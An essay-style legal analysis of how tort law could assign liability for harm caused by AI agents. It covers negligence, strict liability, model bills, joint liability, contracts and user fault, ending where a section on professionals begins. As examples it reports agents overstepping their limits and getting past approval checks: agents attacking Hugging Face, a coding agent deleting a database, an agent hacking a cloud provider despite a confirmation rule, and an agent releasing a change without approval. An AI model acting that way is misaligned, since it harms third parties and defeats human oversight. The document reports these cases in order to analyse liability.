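| Rule | Developer was careless, and the owners can prove it | Developer was careless, but nobody can prove how it trained the model | Developer proves it was careful |
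| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligent upbringing | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Presumed fault | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| Capped no-fault liability, alongside negligence | $2 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Uncapped strict liability | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

#### Negligent upbringing

Under this rule, a developer would have to take reasonable care in training its model and in correcting it after learning of a problem. This mostly repeats ordinary negligence law, but it could settle doubts about whether developers owe a duty to distant strangers, and it would emphasise the duty to act on warnings. Hilbert cites a case establishing that parents must keep supervising a child once they know about the child's cyberbullying. A claimant could make a similar argument about OpenAI, which noticed its agents'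 forbidden internet access weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

Copying the parental cases too closely would make things worse for victims, though. American courts usually want evidence that the parents knew their child had a habit of similar conduct. A developer whose model had often lied and cheated, but had never hacked anyone, might escape liability for the model's first hack.

#### Presumed fault

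Hilbert suggests a rule for AI much like Germany's rule for parents. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

This presumption would help most when the victim has no access to the training records. It would also give developers a reason to keep good records, because even a careful developer would lose if it couldn't prove its care. The EU's new product rules contain some presumptions, but only individuals can use them. Legislators could let both individuals and businesses, such as Hugging Face, use this one.

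The rule would achieve little if the presumption were too easy to rebut. The German parents whose son illegally shared music won largely because they had told him not to. A developer shouldn't win just by showing that it taught its model not to hack. PocketOS gave its coding agent explicit safety rules, and the agent deleted the database anyway. The developer should have to show how the model behaved in realistic tests and what the developer did about the failures.

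#### Capped no-fault liability

Most American parental statutes impose this kind of liability, though only for a child's deliberate wrongs. A similar law for AI could cover acts such as hacking and fraud, which would be deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Unlike the other two rules, it would give victims some compensation even when the developer had been careful.

If capped liability replaced negligence, a low cap could make developers less careful. The training fix costs $3,000 a year for each deployment and reduces the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points. With a $500,000 cap, the fix would reduce the developer's expected liability by 0.6% × $500,000, or $3,000 a year, which equals its cost. With any lower cap, the developer would save money by skipping the fix. Victims should therefore still be able to sue for the full loss if they can prove negligence.

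Liability caps make sense for parents because a large bill could ruin a household. A company with billions of dollars in revenue doesn't need the same protection, so legislators could make the cap rise with revenue. That would protect the three-person company, but the people its agent harmed could recover less than a large developer's victims would for the same loss.

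## Should developers pay even when they were careful?

After the developer and the deployer in the warehouse example take every precaution worth its cost, $2,000 of expected harm a year remains. Negligence law leaves that loss with the owners of the food, while strict liability would require a company to pay it.

American law imposes strict liability on people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, or who keep dangerous animals. Some scholars and legislators want similar rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

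### Is a frontier model like dynamite?

Suppose a construction company blasts rock in a city and breaks a neighbour's windows. The company has to pay even if it was as careful as possible. Section 519 of the Second Restatement sets out this rule for all abnormally dangerous activities, but limits it to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If the company's dynamite truck runs someone over and nothing explodes, the victim has to prove negligence.

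Section 520 gives courts six factors to weigh, and an activity can qualify without meeting all of them:

| Factor | Blasting in a city | Releasing a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Yes, if the model runs in thousands of places |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Sometimes, for example if it can hack critical systems |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Yes | Yes, with current training methods |
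| Activity is uncommon | Yes | Few companies do it, but a great many people use the result |
| Activity is unsuited to its location | Yes | Hard to apply to software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Not necessarily | Probably not, for most models |

The third factor is the easiest to establish. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit that even they don't know what it can do. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought frontier development could conceivably count as an abnormally dangerous activity, since few firms do it and their systems might become able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves, as agents have since done. But they warned that courts are generally quite hesitant to add activities to that category. Ryan Calo's doubt about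 imposing strict liability on something socially useful falls under the last factor.

The Third Restatement replaced the six factors with a shorter test in 2010. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common usage. A developer couldn't avoid liability under this test by showing that its model is useful.

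Whether the risk is "highly significant" depends on how much of the activity a court considers. One careful wholesaler has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year. If 1,000 such businesses use the same agent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 63%. The developer's activity is supplying all of them, so the larger number seems right for a claim against the developer.

Common usage could be a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make their work harder to call uncommon. Their exposure to strict liability could then fall as the danger grew. The usual defence of the common-usage rule is that people who all drive impose similar risks on one another. That defence doesn't fit a developer well, because the owners of the food impose no comparable risk on the developer.

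Courts also distinguish between using something dangerous and selling it. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers, including gun sellers. A blasting company pays for the windows it breaks, but the company that made the dynamite usually doesn't. A developer that publishes its model's weights resembles the dynamite manufacturer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has a weaker argument that it has handed the model over, because the agent can't act without computers the developer controls.

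A hacking test is the closest match to blasting. OpenAI was running one on its own systems, with its own models and the normal protections off, when the models attacked Hugging Face. A court that found such tests abnormally dangerous could make the developer pay for harm caused before it had sold anything, which product liability mostly can't do. Hugging Face might still lose under section 20, because breached servers and copied code may not count as physical harm.

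### Or like a dangerous animal?

The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. The Third Restatement defines wild animals as kinds that people haven't generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that it has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind.

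Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, explains strict liability in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* with the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through a fence and damages his car. He says the neighbour must pay no matter how good the fence was. The traditional rule is more lenient towards dog owners, although many states have stricter statutes for bites.

If a model is like a dog, its developer is strictly liable when it has reason to know that the model hacks and that tendency is abnormal for the model's kind. Anthropic's simulations gave it reason to know that Mythos 5 hacks. But all eight Claude models in the simulated hacking exercise sometimes did something severely harmful, so a developer could argue that its model was no worse than the others. That argument would fail if models are like tigers, because a tiger's owner is liable even if most tigers bite.

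The tiger rule therefore fits better if every leading model has some tendency to hack, and the dog rule fits better if only a few do. Both rules apply to whoever keeps the animal, and a breeder who has sold a dog no longer keeps it. Courts would again have to decide whether a developer still counts as the keeper of a model that a customer has deployed.

### Uses that cost more than they are worth

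If courts apply the Hand formula perfectly, negligence law already makes the developer and the deployer take the right precautions. Strict liability would also affect how many people use the agent and how often, which economists call the activity level. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, is the best-known advocate of strict liability on this ground, and he thinks it should not be restricted to uncommon activities.

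Suppose a year's use of the agent is worth $1,000 to the wholesaler, after paying for the agent and its share of the precautions, but causes $2,000 of expected harm to strangers. Society would be better off if the wholesaler booked its slots by telephone. Under negligence law, the wholesaler would use the agent anyway and keep the $1,000. Under strict liability, the developer would add $2,000 to the price to cover the claims it expects, and the wholesaler would stop using the agent.

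Now suppose 300 of the agent's 1,000 customers are in this position, while the other 700 each gain $6,000 from it. Those 700 would keep the agent even at the higher price.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses using the agent | 1,000 | 700 |
| Their gains, before any payment for accidents | $4.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Expected harm to strangers | $2 million | $1.4 million |
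| Net benefit to society | $2.5 million | $2.8 million |

The effect depends on how the developer charges. If every customer pays a flat $2,000 more, a business that books ten slots a year pays as much for accidents as one that books ten thousand, and neither has a reason to book fewer. A charge for each task would work better. An English judge argued similarly in *Powell v Fall* (1880) that a dangerous machine "ought to be suppressed" if its profits couldn't cover the damage it did.

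A court could reach the same result through negligence law by asking whether the wholesaler should have used the agent at all, but it rarely would. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is slightly prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury decide that the view didn't justify the added risk.

Gabriel Weil thinks the release of a frontier model escapes negligence law in much the same way. If current science can't predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, he argues, the claimant can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 decision by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also searched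 for AI cases in which the developer's defence was that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour, but found only cases in which developers said they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that is too dangerous to release to anyone. But the booking agent is worth releasing to 700 businesses and not to the other 300. A court is very unlikely to find the developer negligent for selling to all of them, so Shavell's argument still applies.

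### Weil's case for making developers pay

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer that follows the best current practice may therefore not have done enough, and the responsible decision may be to wait until the techniques improve. Negligence law gives the developer little reason to wait if a court asks only whether it ran the standard tests.

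He accepts that regulators would struggle to write the right safety rules, because developers know far more about their own systems. He sees this as a reason to make developers pay for any harm their systems cause and let them decide how to prevent it. He doesn't expect this to hold back worthwhile innovation. If a new model's benefits are much larger than its risks, customers should be willing to pay a price that includes the expected damage.

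Strict liability would also make the case easier to prove, because the owners of the food would have to show that the agent caused the loss, but not that any carelessness by the developer did. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates this advantage, because courts often relax the rules on causation when claimants would otherwise have no chance. For example, if a company gave no warning, courts often presume that the customer would have heeded one. But a claimant can't know in advance whether the judge will relax the rules.

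Another argument is about fairness. *Just Strict Liability* contends that handing a machine a task that calls for care wrongs the people affected, because the machine can't perceive or respond as a human would. Whoever hands over the task should therefore pay for the harm, even if using the machine was reasonable. This is more persuasive for a self-driving car than for a booking system, since nobody expects personal care from whoever books a delivery slot. A simpler argument fits the warehouse better. The developer and its customers should pay because they chose the risk and profit from it, while the owners of the food did neither.

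Weil thinks liability works badly for election interference, where no particular person has a claim, and for safety research that benefits the whole industry. Some harms are also too large for any company to pay for, so he wants punitive damages as well. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, he still considered existing law inadequate.

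### What the bills would do

Since courts are reluctant to extend strict liability, its supporters have turned to legislatures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would have the state declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

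- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill counts deaths and injuries whether they happen in a single event or add up over twelve months, and it combines those caused by all of a developer's models. It covers only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a number the state could change. It exempts deployers, users, cloud providers and universities unless a frontier developer controls them, though they can still face ordinary negligence claims.

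Under the rules supported in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful or that the model had acted autonomously. Anyone harmed could sue, including the developer's own customers, whatever the terms of service said. They would have six years from when they discovered the injury, or should have. The developer also couldn't use a contract to make its customers pay the damages. The paper justifies these rules partly by arguing that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's labs.

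That reason applies equally to smaller accidents, which the bill leaves out. Spoiled food worth $2 million is far below the threshold. To cross it, the agent would have to cause more than 500 such accidents in a year, which would take roughly 500,000 careful businesses using it. An owner's right to compensation would depend on how many other owners had also lost their food.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft is closer to what the owners of the food need. Her office released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu and Stanciuc report that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue over harm caused by developers' agents, and that reasonable care would be no defence. Its limits could still change, because sponsors usually publish a discussion draft to get comments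 before they introduce a bill.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the opposite. It would protect developers from lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

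The table shows whether a developer would have to pay under each proposal, assuming the bill covers the company and the victims can prove their case. The careless developer in the last column published the required reports and wasn't reckless.

| Rule | Careful developer, $2 million of spoiled food | Careful developer, $2 billion of property damage | Careless developer, $2 billion of property damage |
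| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | No | No | Yes |
| CLAIM Act draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No | No | No |

The Illinois bill is hard to justify by arguing that strict liability is unfair to careful companies, because negligence law already protects them. The bill would mainly help careless developers.

### Harm the developer can't control

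Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model only taught programming. In another of his examples, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay for a wrong diagnosis if the developer had no reason to distrust the university.

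The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. A company that makes a self-driving system can estimate the accidents because it knows people will use the system to drive. The developer of a frontier model can't list everything its customers will do with it, so an insurer would struggle to set a premium. In the warehouse example, this makes it harder for the developer to estimate the $2,000 it would have to add to its price.

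The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't exclude misuse, and its summary gives helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would therefore have to pay for a terrorist's crime. The argument for making the developer pay is much weaker here than when its agent breaks into a warehouse unprompted, although only the developer can build better safeguards.

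### Useful things that developers might stop offering

Now suppose the agent also helps people who don't pay for it. A year's use is still worth $1,000 to the wholesaler, but it also reduces traffic around the warehouse, which is worth $1,500 to the neighbours. The total benefit is $2,500 and the expected harm is still $2,000, so the wholesaler should use the agent. Under strict liability it wouldn't, because the developer would charge enough to cover the $2,000 of expected harm, and the agent is worth only $1,000 to the wholesaler.

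Shavell and Weil would solve this with a subsidy. If the government paid $1,500 towards each year's use, the wholesaler would keep the agent and the owners of any spoiled food would still get compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many uses. A general grant wouldn't be enough either. If a developer had to pay when someone misused an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it would have a reason to make its model refuse such questions, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would remove the reason, and legislators are unlikely to design one.

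Ball points out that many American innovations developed with some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software. He worries that tort liability could halt progress in software. These examples show that legislators have sometimes thought protection worthwhile, but they don't show that the industries would have failed without it. Some of the protection came with other safeguards. The United States licenses rocket launches, for example, and has a public fund for people injured by vaccines.

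Ball himself isn't sure that AI should keep its protection. As one alternative, he suggests that AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risks of each use and provide for compensating bystanders. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. But bystanders would take no part in the negotiations, so legislators would have to guarantee them adequate compensation before taking away their right to sue.

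### New companies and open models

A three-person company might not survive a single $2 million claim. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, reports that Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil concedes that some developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for harm they caused elsewhere, but victims could find it hard to collect.

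The threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill would spare most small companies. The institute's earlier proposal went further, recommending strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for less capable ones (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Under that proposal, a small developer could escape liability by proving that it had been careful.

Strict liability is harder to justify for open models. Their publishers can't monitor how people use them, fix every copy or charge each user for the risk, so they can't respond to liability in the way Shavell's argument assumes. Publishing a model can also help the public, for example by letting independent researchers study it and defenders find security flaws before criminals do. Ramakrishnan thinks these benefits could sometimes justify publishing even a model with strong hacking abilities, but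 under strict liability the publisher would have to pay for the harm it causes regardless of the benefits.

The model bill would make the publisher strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. The time limit gives publishers some certainty. But the foreseeability requirement does little to protect them, because a publisher can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's safeguards. Publishers would probably respond by keeping their most capable models closed, which may be what the bill's supporters want.

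### A narrower rule

Most of these objections concern strict liability for everything a model contributes to. In a commentary published by LawAI, Weil suggested a narrower version, with strict liability "at least" for harms that come from the inherent danger of building systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. This category is close to harm that originates in training. It would include the warehouse break-in but exclude the programming lessons, because there the thief chose to steal.

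Legislators could also limit the rule to harm suffered by third parties. Customers benefit from the agent, and they can read warnings, compare products and negotiate over who bears which losses. Third parties can do none of these things, so negligence and contract law protect them less well.

A third limit would restrict strict liability to conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Developers would then have no new reason to make their models refuse medical questions, since honestly answering a question about a dose is neither. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability for such clear misbehaviour would avoid most of his objections, because hacking or stealing by a model is already strong evidence that its developer was careless.

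Under these limits, a developer would blame the deployer's set-up, and the victim wouldn't have the training records to respond. The law could presume that the harm originated in training if the logs showed that nobody had asked for the harmful act. The developer could rebut this presumption by rerunning the incident, which it is best able to do. If the model never broke in under ordinary instructions but often did under the deployer's, the deployer would be the better defendant.

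Ramakrishnan would still rather keep negligence law and help claimants prove their case. One option he considers is for the jury to find the developer liable after such misbehaviour unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care. This would usually give the same result as the narrower strict rule, but a developer that proved it had been careful would have to pay for the spoiled food only under the strict rule.

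## How should the loss be divided?

More than one party can be liable for the same accident. Suppose the developer skipped the training fix, the deployer that sells the booking agent skipped the permission limits, and the wholesaler kept using the agent without checks after it had broken into another warehouse a month earlier. The agent then spoils $2 million of strangers' food, and the evidence shows any one of the three could have prevented it. All three were negligent and caused the loss, so the court has to decide how much each pays.

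### Who pays when the deployer can't?

Most American courts use comparative fault, under which the jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose the jury assigns 60% to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the user. The deployer is a small company with only $100,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $1.2 million and the user pays $200,000. The deployer owes $600,000 but can pay only $100,000, so the owners of the food are $500,000 short.

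Under joint and several liability, the owners can collect the whole $2 million from any one defendant. They would probably choose the developer, which could then seek contribution, which means recovering what it paid above its own share from the other two. It would get $200,000 from the user and $100,000 from the deployer, and bear the remaining $1.7 million itself.

A court can also divide the missing $500,000 among the parties that can pay, in proportion to their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds versions of this rule in California court decisions and in statutes in Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon. The developer's share of the fault is six times the user's, so the developer would pay six sevenths of the missing amount.

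| | Several liability | Joint and several liability, with contribution | Shortfall divided in proportion to fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (60%) | $1.2 million | $1.7 million | About $1.63 million |
| Deployer (30%) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| User (10%) | $200,000 | $200,000 | About $271,000 |
| Owners of the food | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

If the wholesaler had the money, the owners could collect all $2 million from it without first pursuing the developer, even though the wholesaler was only 10% at fault. The wholesaler could then recover $1.2 million from the developer and $100,000 from the deployer, but it would bear the other $700,000 unless the court also divided the shortfall.

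Many states therefore apply joint liability only to a defendant with a large share of the fault, often at least 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold, the developer would owe the whole loss and the user would owe only its share. But if the jury had put 50% on the developer and 40% on the deployer, no defendant would reach the threshold. That shift of ten percentage points would reduce what the owners collect by $700,000, to $1.3 million.

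The victim's own fault can matter too. If the owners were 10% to blame because they ignored a warning about the warehouse's security, comparative fault would normally reduce their damages by 10%. Many states give a victim nothing once their share reaches 50% or 51%. A few still use the older American rule of contributory negligence, which gives nothing to a victim who is even 1% at fault. (In England, the same term describes a rule that only reduces the damages.)

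### Should the richest defendant cover the others?

The main argument for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the missing $500,000, and the owners of the food are the only ones who did nothing wrong. They also had no say in who deployed the agent, whereas the developer accepted the deployer as a customer and could have required it to carry insurance. Under several liability, a large business could run its agents through a subsidiary with $100,000 in the bank and leave strangers to bear most of the loss.

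The objection is that a defendant can pay far more than its share. Under a pure version of the rule, a developer that was 1% at fault might have to pay almost everything. A developer with thousands of customers can't inspect them all, and if it required them to carry large insurance policies, many small companies couldn't afford to build agents.

Some evidence also suggests that limiting joint liability makes people safer. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) studied the American states that had limited the rule and found that the changes were associated with fewer accidental deaths. One possible explanation is that victims used to collect everything from the richest defendant, who didn't always seek contribution from the others, so poorer defendants had little reason to be careful. In the warehouse case, the deployer pays $100,000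 if the developer seeks contribution and nothing otherwise.

I expect this effect to be weaker for AI agents, because the developer is often the richest defendant and is also the only one that can change the training. Limiting joint liability would cut the developer's bill in the warehouse case from $1.7 million to $1.2 million. The study also covers deaths across whole states, which often changed several tort rules at around the same time.

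Legislators have taken both approaches. The EU's new product liability directive makes companies jointly liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Nguyen and colleagues treat those exceptions as a precedent for one covering AI.

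*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. The group considered a version of strict liability in which the law would name a company to compensate the victim first, so that the victim would not have to argue over each company's share. That company would then seek contribution from the model's developer and the others in the chain, based partly on how much control each had.

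The group disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Some members worried that it would treat careful and careless companies alike. Contribution could partly solve this, because the company that paid first could recover more from the careless ones. But the companies would still have to argue over complex technical evidence, and the one that paid first might wait years for its money.

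### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

Percentages of blame are hard to calculate, so some economists and lawyers would put the whole loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party can compare the cost of prevention with the cost of accidents, so a court doesn't have to work out which precautions it should take.

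Herbosch and others think harm that originates in training is usually cheapest for the developer to prevent. That depends partly on how many customers the developer has. The $3 million training fix costs $3,000 per business if 1,000 businesses share it, which is more than the $2,000 permission limits, but only $1,000 per business if 3,000 share it.

The idea works best when one precaution is enough, but in the original warehouse example, both the training fix and the permission limits were worth their cost. If the developer alone had to pay for accidents, the deployer would have no financial reason to set limits unless the developer required or paid for them.

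The problem gets harder when the value of one precaution depends on whether the other is taken. Suppose the expected loss is still $20,000 a year. The table shows two cases. In the first, the precautions overlap because either would stop most break-ins. In the second, each precaution needs the other to work, because an untrained agent finds a way around the limits and a trained agent without clear limits can't tell which systems it may enter.

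| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented if they overlap | Loss prevented if they depend on each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training fix only | $3,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| Permission limits only | $2,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | $17,000 | $18,000 |

If the two precautions overlap, it is best to use only the permission limits, so the deployer is the cheapest avoider. If the precautions depend on each other, the parties should use both, and there is no single cheapest avoider.

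Negligence law could fail in the second case. If neither company has acted, the developer can argue that its $3,000 fix alone would have prevented only $1,000 of harm. The deployer can make the same argument about its $2,000 limits. A court that judges each company separately would find neither negligent, even though together they could have prevented $18,000 of harm by spending $5,000.

A court could avoid this by asking what each company should have done if the other had been careful. Or the law could make one of them liable for everything, if the two can easily make a deal. A developer liable for the whole $20,000 would pay for both precautions. Such deals are realistic between a developer and a large deployer, but much less so between a developer and millions of consumers.

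In Carvell and colleagues' theoretical model, how well joint liability works depends on whether others can observe how careful each party was, and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm. With AI agents, care is hard to observe because outsiders rarely see how a developer trained its model.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies often decide who will pay before anything goes wrong. An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss, can go well beyond contribution because it can include that party's own share of the loss. According to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, Docker, which makes tools for building and running software, requires customers to protect it from third parties' claims over what agents do. The AI media company ElevenLabs disclaims liability for output from another company's model. Splunk, a data analysis company, makes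 its customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving its AI's actions.

Companies also write terms for the use of agents on their systems. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* require anyone who lets an agent use the bank's systems to ensure that the agent follows the bank's conditions. They also contain an indemnity for losses from certain data breaches, including a breach at another company with which the client shared customer account data. A client could therefore have to pay for a security failure at the company that runs its agent.

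Sometimes the customer bears the loss even without an indemnity. US federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments, but CBA, a trade group for retail banks, warns that this protection may not apply to payments by agents. If you give your card to another person and they buy something you didn't intend, you may be liable for it, and a bank could argue that giving your card details to an agent is no different.

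#### What a contract can't do

A contract ordinarily binds only those who agreed to it, a principle lawyers call privity. The developer and the deployer can agree that the deployer will pay for every accident, but the owners of the food never signed that agreement and can still sue the developer. Solicitors Journal, comparing the Singapore paper with the UK taskforce's statement, also finds contracts less useful for outside victims.

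An indemnity also protects a company only as far as the company that gave it can pay. Suppose the deployer has promised to cover all of the developer's losses. The owners collect $2 million from the developer, which recovers $200,000 from the user and $100,000 from the deployer, which is all the deployer has left. The developer still bears $1.7 million, the same as it would have without the indemnity.

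If the deployer is rich, however, the same clause makes the deployer bear the full $1.8 million and the developer nothing. The owners are fully compensated either way, but the developer no longer has a financial reason to spend $3,000 on the training fix. The deployer could in theory demand the fix or a lower price, but a small deployer choosing among a few large developers probably couldn't.

Nguyen and colleagues think developers and deployers, which are usually companies, are well placed to negotiate over who pays. The Singapore group worries more about unequal bargaining power, particularly for consumers. It notes that if every company in the chain relied on disclaimers, the user would end up bearing the loss. Singapore and some other jurisdictions already limit the effect of disclaimers.

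#### A bill that would cancel these clauses

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would treat frontier models as products. It would void any clause that makes another company in the supply chain indemnify the developer for liability under the bill, and any terms of service that waive or limit claims under it. Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause harm through a defective model would be jointly and severally liable, and could then seek contribution from one another. In dividing the loss, the court would consider how much each contributed to the defect and how much it knew about the model's behaviour.

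The ban on indemnities protects only developers' direct customers, so the company that sells the booking agent could still ask the wholesaler to indemnify it. The bill also defines a deployer as anyone who "uses, operates, integrates, or makes available" a frontier model, even for their own purposes. The man who wanted a place in a fitness class would therefore be a deployer and could, in principle, be jointly liable with the company that trained the model.

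His protection would be a clause that makes each party liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. If that means a party with a small causal role owes only a small share, the bill doesn't really create joint liability. Otherwise, an ordinary user could owe the whole loss. Legislators who use the bill should choose one meaning and exempt consumers who used the agent normally.

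### How much of the blame belongs to the user?

The Singapore group tested its ideas on a case very similar to the Australian one. Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her personal details is on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the provider to get the document, prolonging the outage and exposing other customers' files. Some of those customers have their identities stolen.

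Alice had told the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. Its written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The company that sold the agent had told users they remained responsible for whatever it did.

That disclaimer might matter in a dispute between Alice and the company, but it doesn't give the cloud provider a claim against her. The provider would have to show that she was careless. The group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, at least for a general-purpose agent sold to the public. It also doubted that users should have to watch an agent constantly. I think Alice clearly met the reasonable-user standard, since she went to more trouble than most people would.

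#### What counts as misuse?

A user who tells an agent to hack someone has misused it and should bear much of the loss. The same is true of a business that keeps using an agent after seeing it hack a warehouse. But a user who gives an ordinary instruction, such as "book me a place", hasn't misused the agent just because the agent chose an illegal method, since otherwise every accident would count as misuse.

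There are harder cases in between, such as "get me in, whatever it takes". A human assistant would understand that this doesn't include burglary, and a developer can train its agent to understand that too. I would put some of the blame on the user only if they had reason to think that the agent might take the phrase literally. Developers should also expect a certain amount of misuse. The Future of Life Institute's bill would have courts consider how well a model's safeguards resist foreseeable attempts to get around them. (The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable for dangerous misuse, among other things.)

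#### Switching off confirmations

Many agents can ask for approval before they spend money, delete files or log in somewhere new. The wholesaler looks careless if it switches this feature off to save time, but that matters only if the feature would have prevented the accident. Alice effectively had the feature switched on, and the agent ignored it. A member of the Singapore group described another agent that couldn't get approval for a software change because the head of engineering was off work in a different time zone, and that found a way to release the change anyway.

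A court could have the warehouse incident rerun 100 times with confirmations on. If the agent asked before breaking in on 90 of those runs, the wholesaler's decision to switch confirmations off probably caused the loss. If it asked on only five, the decision made little difference.

If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, most people will either turn the requests off or approve them without reading. The Singapore group discussed letting routine, low-risk actions proceed without approval and requiring it only for important ones. A deployer that offers only a choice between constant interruptions and no checks should share the blame when its customers choose no checks.

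#### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Under American hacking law, much can depend on who counts as the one acting. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court had decided customers' permission wasn't enough to authorize the agent's access to Amazon's site.

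That is no longer the law, because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," the judges wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

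The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. Comet is a browser on the customer's own computer, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to go next, but those servers never connect directly to Amazon's. A company whose own servers connected to the victim's would find it harder to rely on this ruling.

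The decision helps Perplexity but could hurt its customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its own customers through its terms of service.

By the same reasoning, the wholesaler in the warehouse case would be the one accessing the warehouse's computers, not the company that sold the agent. But the wholesaler never meant to access them, and the federal hacking law requires intent, so perhaps nobody broke it. Negligence claims would be unaffected, because the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. A software trade association that supported Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against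 Perplexity AI* (2026).

#### Doctors, lawyers and other professionals

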